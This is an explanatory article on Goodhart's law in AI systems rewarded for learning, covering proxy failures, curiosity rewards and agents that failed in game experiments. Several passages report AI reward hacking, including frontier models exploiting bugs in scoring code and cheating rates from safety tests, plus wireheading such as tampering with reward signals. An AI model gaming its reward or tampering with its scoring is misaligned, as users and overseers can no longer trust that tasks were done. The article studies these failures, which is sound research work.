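# Goodhart's law in AI systems rewarded for learning

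## What are Goodhart's law and a built-in reward for learning?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once someone starts optimising it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

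The law matters in artificial intelligence because developers train many systems by giving them a score to maximise, and the score is rarely exactly what the developers want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth lists everyday parallels, such as measuring test scores when we care about education or counting steps when we care about health. Some AI systems, though, earn their score for learning itself, for instance by predicting their surroundings better than they did before. Such a score looks much harder to cheat on than a test.

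The target, G, is what the designers want, such as for a system to learn more things that are true and worth knowing. The proxy, M, is a measurable quantity that stands in for G. Goodhart's law is the tendency of M to stop tracking G once M is optimised.

### Rewards from outside and from within

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with γ between 0 and 1. Optimisation is the search for a policy with a higher expected return, and more optimisation pressure means a more intensive search.

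Most rewards are extrinsic, meaning that an expert writes a function that rewards success at some outside task, such as scoring points in a game. An intrinsic reward depends on the learner's own state, such as its surprise or its improvement. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difference with two pupils, one who does the mathematics homework because it is interesting and one who does it for the grade. They also warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who works hard at school to get a job later has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the reward is in the outside world.

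On this account, an extrinsic reward function stays the same whatever the agent has already experienced, while an intrinsic one changes with experience, so the same observation may earn a high reward the first time and none the tenth. Designers commonly combine the two in a weighted sum, which *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes, and either weight can be zero. They add the intrinsic part mostly because extrinsic rewards are often so rare that an agent acting at random never finds one.

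### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that tend to run together in ordinary talk about the law.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form and, in their view, the one that no inexact measure can avoid. Suppose the proxy is the target plus random noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$. For example, a university that admits the applicants with the highest exam marks selects for both knowledge and luck on the day. If knowledge and luck contribute equally to the spread of marks, and both follow a bell curve, an applicant 20 marks above average is expected to be only 10 marks' worth above average in knowledge. This is disappointing but not yet harmful, since the admitted students still know more than the average applicant. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that harder selection keeps helping when extreme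 values are more common in the target than in the noise. As extreme values become relatively more common in the noise, harder selection first stops helping and then lowers the target.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection favours values so extreme that the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Hours of study predict knowledge well among pupils who study between one and four hours a day, but if a school selects pupils who log sixteen hours, they will be exhausted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. Early in training, high proxy reward accompanies real quality. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the evaluator, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

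In causal Goodhart, the person relying on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks the link between M and G. A teacher who drills general test-taking technique may raise marks on two different tests and weaken the correlation between them. A cruder example is a teacher who rewrites the marks, which changes M but not G.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. The American social scientist Donald Campbell described a case in a 1976 essay, reprinted as Campbell (2011). In Texarkana, outside contractors brought teaching machines into schools to help children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. They taught the answers to items that were going to appear on the final test, and argued that the contract defined the goal as better scores on that one test. Campbell also reports rumours that some programmes gave the initial test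 in a way that depressed scores, or took only the lowest scorers, whose marks would tend to rise on a second test anyway. He admits that his evidence is largely anecdotal, but the case is still relevant because the contractors were paid for improvement rather than for a level of attainment.

### Hackable proxies

Reward hacking is getting high reward in a way that does not serve the target. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it as models converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A much-cited early example is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the course. More recent cases involve far more capable systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code instead of solving the task. When asked, the models could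 recognise that this was not what the user wanted.

The behaviour has become rarer in some systems. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that by late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other models cheated in 10% or more. The numbers come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, which lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%.

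Wireheading is the more radical form, in which an agent gets reward by tampering with the reward signal or the inputs that feed it. For example, an agent might overwrite the memory register that holds its reward, or cover its own camera because darkness happens to score well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat such tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the border between the two blurry.

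Their main contribution is a definition of when a proxy leaves room for hacking at all. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy π under the proxy and $J_G(\pi)$ its expected return under the true reward, meaning the reward function that would capture the target exactly. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

$$J_M(\pi) < J_M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_G(\pi) > J_G(\pi').$$

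In words, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. For example, a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), and each cleaned room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

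The two-room proxy works for the robot only because the robot has just a handful of possible policies. Over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy. The proof is short for policies that may flip a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the two scores never disagree and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best on both and one that is worst on both, and follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy π matches this mixture on the proxy at some value λ = α, and on the true reward at some λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture with λ halfway between them scores higher than π on one measure and lower on the other, so the pair is hackable. Therefore α must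 equal β for every policy, and the two scores rank all policies alike. This argument does not work for policies that choose afresh at each step from the current state alone, because the mixture is usually not a policy of that kind. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for those policies separately, using the fact that expected return is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state.

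This standard is arguably too demanding, as Skalse and colleagues concede. It counts a proxy as hackable even when it disagrees with the true reward only about policies that training would never reach. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could in principle do enormous good by solving climate change and get no proxy reward for it, but that mismatch is no cause for worry. A proxy can therefore be hackable without training ever leading to a bad policy.

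### Why the true reward rises and then falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation of why training so often takes a bad path, and why it usually goes well at first.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a many-dimensional space, and the points for all possible policies fill a convex solid with flat faces. Expected return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that state and action, so every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The proxy and true rewards therefore correspond to two directions with an angle θ between them.

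Training starts somewhere inside the solid and moves in the direction of the proxy arrow. As long as θ is less than 90 degrees, each step raises both the proxy and the true reward. Eventually the path reaches a face and turns to slide along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls. The same can happen at each later face, and the risk grows because each turn takes the path further from the direction of the proxy arrow. Similarly, a pupil with free evenings can raise both marks and understanding by studying more, but once the evenings are full, raising marks further may mean giving up some understanding to practise exam technique.

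Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly drawn true rewards and proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of their experiments. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often the drop happens in real systems, but the experiments show that it can happen without a clever adversary.

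The same geometry gives a safe rule for when to stop training. If the designers know an upper limit θ on the angle, they can stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. Past that point, some true reward within the permitted angle would start to fall. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The guarantee does not hold if the designers set the limit on the angle too low.

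Limited resources produce the same pattern without any reinforcement learning. In an example from Neth, true value is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below zero, and resources impose the limit $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. Someone who starts at x = 3, y = 3 and then maximises happiness alone ends near x = 4.25, y = 0, and total value drops from 6 to about 4.25. Someone who starts at x = 2, y = 2 and does the same ends in the same place, but total value rises from 4 to about 4.25, so a bad proxy can still help someone who starts low enough.

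*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result named "Goldilocks' law". An agent pursuing a flawed proxy can improve on the present state of affairs if its capabilities are suitably constrained, but a sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want.

### Three meanings of drift

People use "drift" for several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

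Proxy drift is the growing gap between proxy and target as optimisation proceeds. The system does what it is rewarded for, which is the wrong thing. In a school, for example, a pupil's marks rise while their understanding does not improve.

Learned-goal mismatch occurs when a trained system comes to pursue something other than the reward that trained it. For example, a pupil who gets marks for correct answers in mathematics may come to care about pleasing teachers rather than about the marks or the mathematics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* distinguishes this gap between the trained system and its training objective from the gap between that objective and the true goal. Even a flawless reward would not rule out learned-goal mismatch.

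A system may also change its own objective, like a student who drops the syllabus and writes a new exam. Some researchers want systems to do this in a controlled way. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for curious agents built on language models. In the most open-ended form, the agent chooses what to investigate and can propose its own benchmark or measure of fitness. If it does, the designers' original proxy may no longer describe what the system is optimising.

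Most of what follows concerns proxy drift.

### Nothing to fake?

In all the failures above, the score was separate from what it stood for. The Texarkana pupils could get the answers without the education, and the boat could get the points without running the race. A reward given only for learning seems to leave nothing to fake. According to Amayuelas and colleagues, research on artificial curiosity began by rewarding agents for surprising observations and later moved to rewarding the rate at which their errors fall, so that the reward tracked what the agent "is coming to understand". To earn this reward, an agent has to predict better than it did before, which means it has learned something. There is no examiner to influence, and if every process in the system earns its reward this way, there is also no separate goal module (a component that holds the objective and scores plans for the rest)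 for the other parts to deceive.

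## How can learning be measured and turned into a reward?

Designers cannot directly measure how much a system knows. They can only measure things that usually go along with knowledge, such as how often the system has seen something, how badly it predicts, or how fast its predictions improve. Every reward for learning is therefore a proxy, and each one leaves out something different.

To compare them, suppose an agent can spend 1,000 steps watching either of two screens. One shows the result of a fair coin toss at each step. The other shows a string of zeros and ones that looks just as random at first but follows a rule the agent can learn. A designer who wants the agent to learn wants it to watch the second screen. Surprise is usually measured in bits. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its surprise is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0 for a certain event and 1 for an even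 chance. For the coin, the predictor's surprise stays at 1 bit per step. For the pattern, its average surprise also starts at 1 bit but halves every 10 steps, so after t steps it is $2^{-t/10}$ bits.

### Counting visits

A simple approach is to reward the agent for visiting states it has rarely visited. If n(s) is the number of times it has visited state s, the bonus is $1/n(s)$ or $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. With the square root, 1,000 steps in front of either screen give a total bonus of about 62. The bonus depends only on the number of visits, so the agent receives it whether or not it learns anything.

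Counts also become uninformative in large environments, because the agent visits most states at most once (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). A camera image almost never repeats exactly, so nearly every image counts as new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaces the count with a "pseudo-count". A model estimates how common each observation is, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much that estimate changes when the agent sees the observation. An image the agent has never seen can then have a pseudo-count above zero if it resembles earlier ones. But the choice of model now determines which images count as similar, and therefore which count as new.

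### Paying for surprise

Prediction error pays the agent for whatever its predictor got wrong:

$$r_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid \text{everything seen before } t)$$

where $x_t$ is the observation at step t. Over 1,000 steps this pays 1,000 bits for the coin. For the pattern it pays the sum of $2^{-t/10}$, which is about 15 bits. An agent that maximises this reward will watch the coin. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a television showing static, and it has trapped agents in real experiments.

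In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) writes that his first curiosity reward, from 1990, had this flaw. It rested on the optimistic assumption that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. Burda and colleagues list four reasons why the error may be high, of which only the first is a good reason to explore: the predictor has seen too few similar cases, the outcome is random, the predictor is too simple or lacks information, or training failed to find the best predictor available.

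One repair is to change what the agent has to predict. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so a reward for errors in predicting pixels would keep it staring at the tree. Their curiosity module first trains a network to look at two successive images and guess which action the agent took in between. To do this, the network turns each image s into a short list of numbers, its features $\phi(s)$. A second network then predicts the features of the next image from the current features and the action, and the reward is its error:

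$$r_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat\phi$ is the prediction and η sets the scale. Since the leaves do not help to guess the action, training does not push the features to include them. An agent with only this reward got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

The drawback is that the agent gets almost no reward for learning about things its actions do not change. If it only watches the two screens, neither the coin nor the pattern helps to identify what it did, so the features can omit both and the reward for both is near zero. Such an agent would have no reason to study the orbits of the planets. Pathak and colleagues accept this for things that do not affect the agent. They wanted the features to cover things that the agent cannot control but that can affect it, such as a car with another driver, but the features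 are trained only to help identify the agent's own actions.

Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, takes the randomness out of the prediction problem altogether. A target network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$ learns to imitate it. The reward is the imitation error:

$$r_t = \lVert \hat f(x_t) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

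The target always gives the same output for the same input, so the imitator's error is high only where it has had little practice. In a test with handwritten digits, the imitator trained on many zeros and a few examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with rare rewards, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

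In effect, this method detects unfamiliar sights. The coin shows only heads or tails, so the imitator soon learns to match the target on both, and the reward rightly disappears. But the pattern shows only zeros and ones, so its reward disappears just as fast, whether or not the agent has learned the rule. The method also relies on the imitator being imperfect, because if it matched the target on every input, nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues found that ordinary training does not generalise that well.

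### Paying for changed beliefs

Information gain comes closer to what people mean by learning. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and h for everything the agent has seen so far. The agent holds a probability for each possible θ, and a new observation x changes those probabilities. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new beliefs (the posterior) from the old ones (the prior):

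$$r = D_{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid h, x)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid h)\big) = \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid h, x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid h, x)}{p(\theta \mid h)}$$

An agent gets a reward of 1 bit for an observation that rules out half of a set of equally likely hypotheses. It gets no reward for tossing a coin it already knows is fair. If it starts with no idea of a coin's bias, 1,000 tosses move its beliefs by about 4 bits in total, and more than half of that comes from the first 100 tosses.

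Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove exactly how this relates to surprise. For an ideal Bayesian predictor,

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{noise}$$

where the noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the predictor knew θ. The rule fixes every symbol of the pattern, so the noise is zero and all 15 bits are information. For a coin that the agent knows to be fair, all 1,000 bits are noise.

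Information gain is hard to compute because it requires beliefs about every possible environment. *VIME* (2016) uses a shortcut that treats each weight of a neural network as an independent bell curve, which gives the divergence a simple formula. Aubret and colleagues still conclude that information gain is hard to estimate efficiently and to use in difficult tasks. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to estimate information gain using in-context learning, in which a trained model adapts to new data in its input without changing its weights. They prove that no reward built from finitely many of such a model's predictions gives the right average in every environment, but they get a good approximation in settings where the result of each experiment doesn't depend on the state the last one left behind.

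Information gain also misses what a learner gains by working out the consequences of its beliefs, because an ideal Bayesian already knows them all. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play at board games using only the rules and practice against itself. Classical information theory appears to imply that AlphaZero learned little or nothing, which is clearly wrong. The paper instead proposes epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. A rough measure of epiplexity is the area under the learner's loss curve and above its final loss. This area is 0 for the coin and about 15 bits for the pattern. The paper adds that epiplexity does not measure whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

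### Paying for improvement

Learning progress is the fall in a learner's error. In one common version, the learner predicts an observation, learns from it and then predicts it again:

$$r_t = \log_2 p_{\text{after}}(x_t) - \log_2 p_{\text{before}}(x_t)$$

In the example, the reward at each step is the previous average loss minus the current one. These rewards sum to the starting loss minus the final loss, so the agent earns about 1 bit in total for watching the pattern and 0 for watching the coin. It therefore watches the pattern, as it should, and has a reason to leave once it has learned the rule. But any fall from 1 bit to 0 earns the same reward, whether the agent has learned how a planet moves or how a wallpaper pattern repeats.

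When an agent performs tasks instead of making predictions, designers can measure its learning by the change in its success rate. A related but cruder method for training language models rewards one model for posing problems that another solves only some of the time.

For years, measuring learning progress took too much computation, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to do it. Hou, An and Du (2025) propose one in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They train a second network alongside the predictor to estimate the predictor's error before its last update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Under simplifying assumptions, including noise that follows a bell curve, they prove that the reward is zero when the information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the gain. This bound guarantees a large reward for a large gain, but it does not rule out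 a large reward for a small one.

Compression progress, Schmidhuber's own measure, applies the idea of improvement to everything the agent has ever seen. A compressor is a program that stores data in fewer bits by exploiting regularities in it. If C(h) is the number of bits that a compressor needs for the agent's whole history h, the reward for improving the compressor is

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h)$$

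Schmidhuber insists that both compressors work on the same history. Otherwise the agent could appear to improve just by moving on to easier data.

In the example, the loss on the pattern falls from 0.536 to 0.5 bits between steps 9 and 10. That saves 0.036 bits on each of the 10 symbols so far, so the reward is 0.36 bits. Over 1,000 steps, the savings add up to about 15 bits for the pattern and 0 for the coin. Strictly, C also includes the length of the compressor, so the bits needed to write down the rule are subtracted from this total.

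This reward favours rules that apply to many observations. The same improvement earns a hundred times more reward after 1,000 observations than after 10, because it shortens the description of every one. However, only the agent's own observations count, so an agent that has seen only wallpaper would get a large reward for a theory of wallpaper. An agent might also encrypt simple data and later be rewarded for "discovering" the key.

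### Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity, science and art

Schmidhuber argues that compression progress explains much of what people find interesting. In this theory, data is beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it in few bits, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter. If $B(D,t)$ is the beauty of data D at time t, its interestingness is the rate at which its beauty grows:

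$$I(D,t) \sim \frac{\partial B(D,t)}{\partial t}$$

A dark room and a screen of static are both boring, because nobody can compress the darkness any further or the static at all.

Science fits the theory most easily. Newton's law of gravity is brief and simplifies the description of every falling apple, and Einstein's theory compresses some of the deviations that Newton's left unexplained. On this view, scientists choose experiments that will produce data with regularities nobody knew about. Artists similarly combine familiar things so that the whole takes fewer bits to describe than the parts do separately. Schmidhuber says the same of jokes. Listeners tire of a song after hearing it ten times in a row and get nothing from one with a completely strange rhythm and tonality, but they enjoy one just unfamiliar enough to reveal a new regularity. The main difference between science and art is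 that scientists write down the regularity they find, while someone looking at a painting may only feel it.

The support for this theory is mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber describes noticing that he grinned whenever he made progress at juggling. He also cites a 2005 experiment by Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi, in which information gain predicted some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier measures. He proposes a more direct test, in which people would learn hidden patterns and report whether they enjoy it most when their predictions improve fastest. Even if the theory is right about people, compression progress may not be a good target for a machine. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

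### Forecasting progress

A system that chooses what to study also has to forecast which subjects are worth studying, because it may have millions to choose from and can't try them all. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, observe that information gain, learning progress and compression progress all measure learning only after the learner has done the studying.

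The obvious solution is to learn to forecast progress, but researchers give three reasons why this is difficult. A subject offers less to learn as the learner masters it, so the correct forecast keeps changing. Finding out how much progress a subject offers may take a whole training run. And when a model trains on large batches, it is hard to tell which examples helped. *MAGELLAN* (2025) describes a partial success. A language-model agent learned to estimate its own learning progress across a large set of goals expressed in words, using the similarities between goals. It used these estimates to choose what to practise and mastered all the goals.

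Herrmann and Schmidhuber ask a more basic question, which is whether past progress says anything about future progress at all. Imagine a search for shorter descriptions of some data that tries simple models first and more complex ones later. The search has reached models that take t bits to write down, and the last model that shortened the description took m bits. The gap t − m is the stagnation length. They prove that the chance of any further improvement is roughly

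$$2^{-(t-m)}$$

up to a factor that depends on the length of the data. Each extra bit of stagnation halves the chance, and ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold.

The proof works by counting. If the shortest description of a string takes k bits and m of them describe its structure, the other k − m bits are random. About $2^{k-m}$ strings therefore share the same record of improvements. For a given k, every extra bit of structure halves that number, so data with more structure still to find is rarer. How recent the last improvement was matters, while the size and number of earlier ones hardly do. This goes against common practice, including that of *MAGELLAN*, which mainly considers the size of recent progress.

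The result also depends on where the data comes from. It holds if the data is typed at random. It also holds if a randomly typed program produces the data, and the expected progress is then much larger. But if the data tends to come from programs that run quickly, the theory predicts almost no further progress, because a search would already have found any quick program that gives a shorter description.

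These proofs concern running times that no physical computer could reach, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also tested the idea on small programs. They ran every program up to a certain length in three very simple systems that can in principle compute anything: about 120 million programs in a system for rewriting strings of letters, 34 million in a one-dimensional grid of cells called Rule 110, and 2.3 billion in the minimal programming language Brainfuck. Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. When several programs produced the same output, they recorded how the length of the shortest one fell as they allowed more running time. In all three systems, the longer this length had gone without falling, the less it fell afterward, on average.

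The outputs of tiny programs are not much like the subjects people study. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves expect that in rich domains such as biology or the weather, a long record of discoveries predicts future progress better than the date of the last discovery. Their rule suits a learner that knows nothing else about a subject. A mathematician who followed it would give up on a problem that takes years of work without results to solve.

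### Asking a language model what is interesting

None of these forecasts measures whether the progress is worth making. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, give the example of an agent that forever learns to arrange silverware in slightly new ways, making real learning progress with each arrangement. They use a language model to assess which progress is worthwhile, on the grounds that its training data includes a vast amount of text in which people discuss what they find interesting or boring.

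They tested this in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. They took 15 tasks that they considered interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agents always failed. One agent practised tasks at random, and another favoured tasks on which its success rate was changing. A third did the same, but practised tasks a thousand times less often if GPT-3 judged them boring. The random agent learned 4 tasks, including 3 of the 15 interesting ones. The agent with learning progress alone learned 55, including 9 interesting ones, and the agent that also used GPT-3 learned 82, including 14 interesting ones.

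The GPT-3 judge did almost as well as a version given the researchers' own labels. This shows that GPT-3 labelled collecting more wood as dull, as the researchers did, but that is much easier to judge than whether a scientific question is promising.

Zhang and colleagues apply Goodhart's law first to hand-made formulas for interest, since an agent rewarded for novelty can produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface. They then apply it to their own method, which uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. In their experiments the model only filtered tasks, and nothing was trained to earn high ratings from it. The researchers expect that the ratings might stop being a good guide if designers trained a task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. They propose to keep correcting the model with fresh human feedback.

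Herrmann and Schmidhuber agree that the method has worked in practice, but object that it effectively selects what a human would want to learn next. An AI system's architecture and knowledge differ from a human's, so it may learn most from something else. They also argue that language models have no special insight into what they are about to learn, and that human taste may be a poor guide in fields that no human has explored.

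It's also unclear how well language models capture human taste. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models with 63 people who rated competition mathematics problems. The models' average ratings agreed well with people's, accounting for 48% to 78% of the variation. But difficulty accounted for only 47% of the variation in interest for the typical person, and 90% or more for the reasoning models. The study used only 18 problems, but if the finding holds more widely, a system that optimised a reasoning model's ratings could look for hard problems rather than interesting ones.

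## How have curiosity-driven agents failed in experiments?

Most experiments with curious agents take place in video games and simulated mazes. These have a score or goal that the agent doesn't need to know about, so researchers can check whether an agent that collects a lot of curiosity reward also makes progress in the game or maze. Often it does, and the reasons help explain the failures.

### Playing without a score

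In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' reward was their error in predicting features of the next image. The researchers used the game score only to measure performance. The agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games with features trained to help predict the agent's own actions, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

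The study offers two explanations. The first is that game designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that looks for novelty tends to make progress. In Breakout, for example, the player scores by hitting bricks with a ball, and each hit makes the pattern of remaining bricks more complicated. The second is that a curious agent avoids dying because death sends it back to the start, which it has seen many times and can predict well. The researchers removed the signal that marks the end of a game so that nothing else would discourage dying. That signal can reveal the goal, since in Breakout a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score.

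Both explanations depend on features of the games rather than of the reward. If a game restarted somewhere new after each death, the same reward would favour dying. Even in the original games, pursuing curiosity sometimes failed to raise the score. In Pong, the rallies grew longer while the score levelled off, because the agent was maximising bounces of the ball instead of points. When a curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the program running the game began cycling through random background colours. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents could do worse than random play.

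### The noisy TV

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy TV thought experiment in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent with no curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with the bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically because the agent could now create randomness itself and earn the bonus without making progress through the maze. Some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

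The study reported no such trouble in ordinary games, but Burda and colleagues found it in Montezuma's Revenge in their later work on random network distillation. They trained agents on the game score plus a curiosity bonus. One agent, whose bonus was its error in predicting features of the next screen, ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the previous action at random now and then, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Near a doorway, it was impossible to predict whether one more step would take the agent through, so the error stayed high however long the agent practised. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no curiosity bonus and 8,152 for an agent with the random network distillation bonus.

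Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found another natural noisy TV in the game Bank Heist. Their agent predicts both the next observation and how noisy it will be, and gets less reward for surprise where it expects noise.

### Dancing with skulls

Random network distillation solved the doorway problem, but once its agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often kept returning to things that could kill them. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall. They suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into, so these situations remain rare in the agent's experience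 and continue to look new.

The way the researchers counted rewards may have reduced how much the agent lost by taking the risk. They let curiosity rewards from after a game over count towards the agent's return, because an agent that lost all future reward by dying might be too cautious to explore. They counted game points only until the game ended, because otherwise an agent could have collected an easy reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated this forever.

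The bonus also failed to encourage long-term planning. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the player must open two locked doors at the end. The level has six doors but only four keys, and each key works once, so the player must leave two easier doors closed. Opening those easier doors brings an immediate reward, and the curiosity bonus for saving the keys was too small to outweigh it, so the agents only rarely stumbled on the right strategy.

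### Detachment and derailment

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, proposed two other reasons why curious agents stall. They call these detachment and derailment.

Detachment happens because curiosity reward runs out in places that the agent has already visited. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the western maze, then wanders into the eastern one and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the western maze still offers plenty of reward, but the agent has used up the reward along the way there. It has probably also lost the route, since training a neural network on new experience tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The agent may therefore never return to the unexplored half.

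In derailment, the agent still has a target but fails to reach it. Curiosity-driven agents usually add some randomness to their actions to discover new places. If the route to a promising place requires a hundred precise moves, that randomness will usually spoil at least one of them.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and how it reached them. It chooses a promising state, returns there without any random actions, and then explores. At the time, the best curious agents averaged around 11,500 points in Montezuma's Revenge, and none had scored above zero in Pitfall under the standard test conditions. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 in Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific information. When the archive also recorded facts such as the agent's room and the keys it held, the average rose to 666,474.

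These scores do not prove that detachment and derailment held the earlier agents back, because Go-Explore could return to old states by restoring a saved copy of the game and the other agents could not. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports a closer comparison, using a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. A curious agent was given the same description of states as Go-Explore and rewarded for reaching rarely visited ones. After a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore needed for its exploration, it had not found a single task reward. It earned curiosity reward for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the paper attributes to derailment. Go-Explore still had the advantage of restoring saved states in this test, but the paper also describes a version that returns to old states with a learned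 policy instead, and this version explored even more efficiently.

### When everything looks familiar

A curiosity reward can also fail because its novelty detector stops working. Random network distillation detects novelty with an imitator network, which must do well on familiar inputs and badly on new ones. The blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* describes three ways the imitator can lose this property, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours' states.

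One way to remove the extra reward for novelty is to use networks that process the grid in 3-by-3 blocks. A block of nine on-off cells has only 512 possible patterns. In the simplest such network, an imitator that has learned the target's response to each pattern will match it on any grid, so a completely new scene earns no more than an old one. Another way is to start the target network with weights close to zero. Its output is then about 0.5 for every input, and the imitator only has to learn that one number. Burda and colleagues similarly warn that the target's output may carry very little information if designers don't rescale the observations first.

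The third case was caused by a bug that replaced the target with a new random network at the start of every episode. The imitator had to start learning again each time, so the rewards went up even though there was nothing new to see. The agent in this project could not exploit the bug because it could not act on its world. An agent that could trigger such a reset would be rewarded for doing so, which would be wireheading.

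### Bonuses that cancel out

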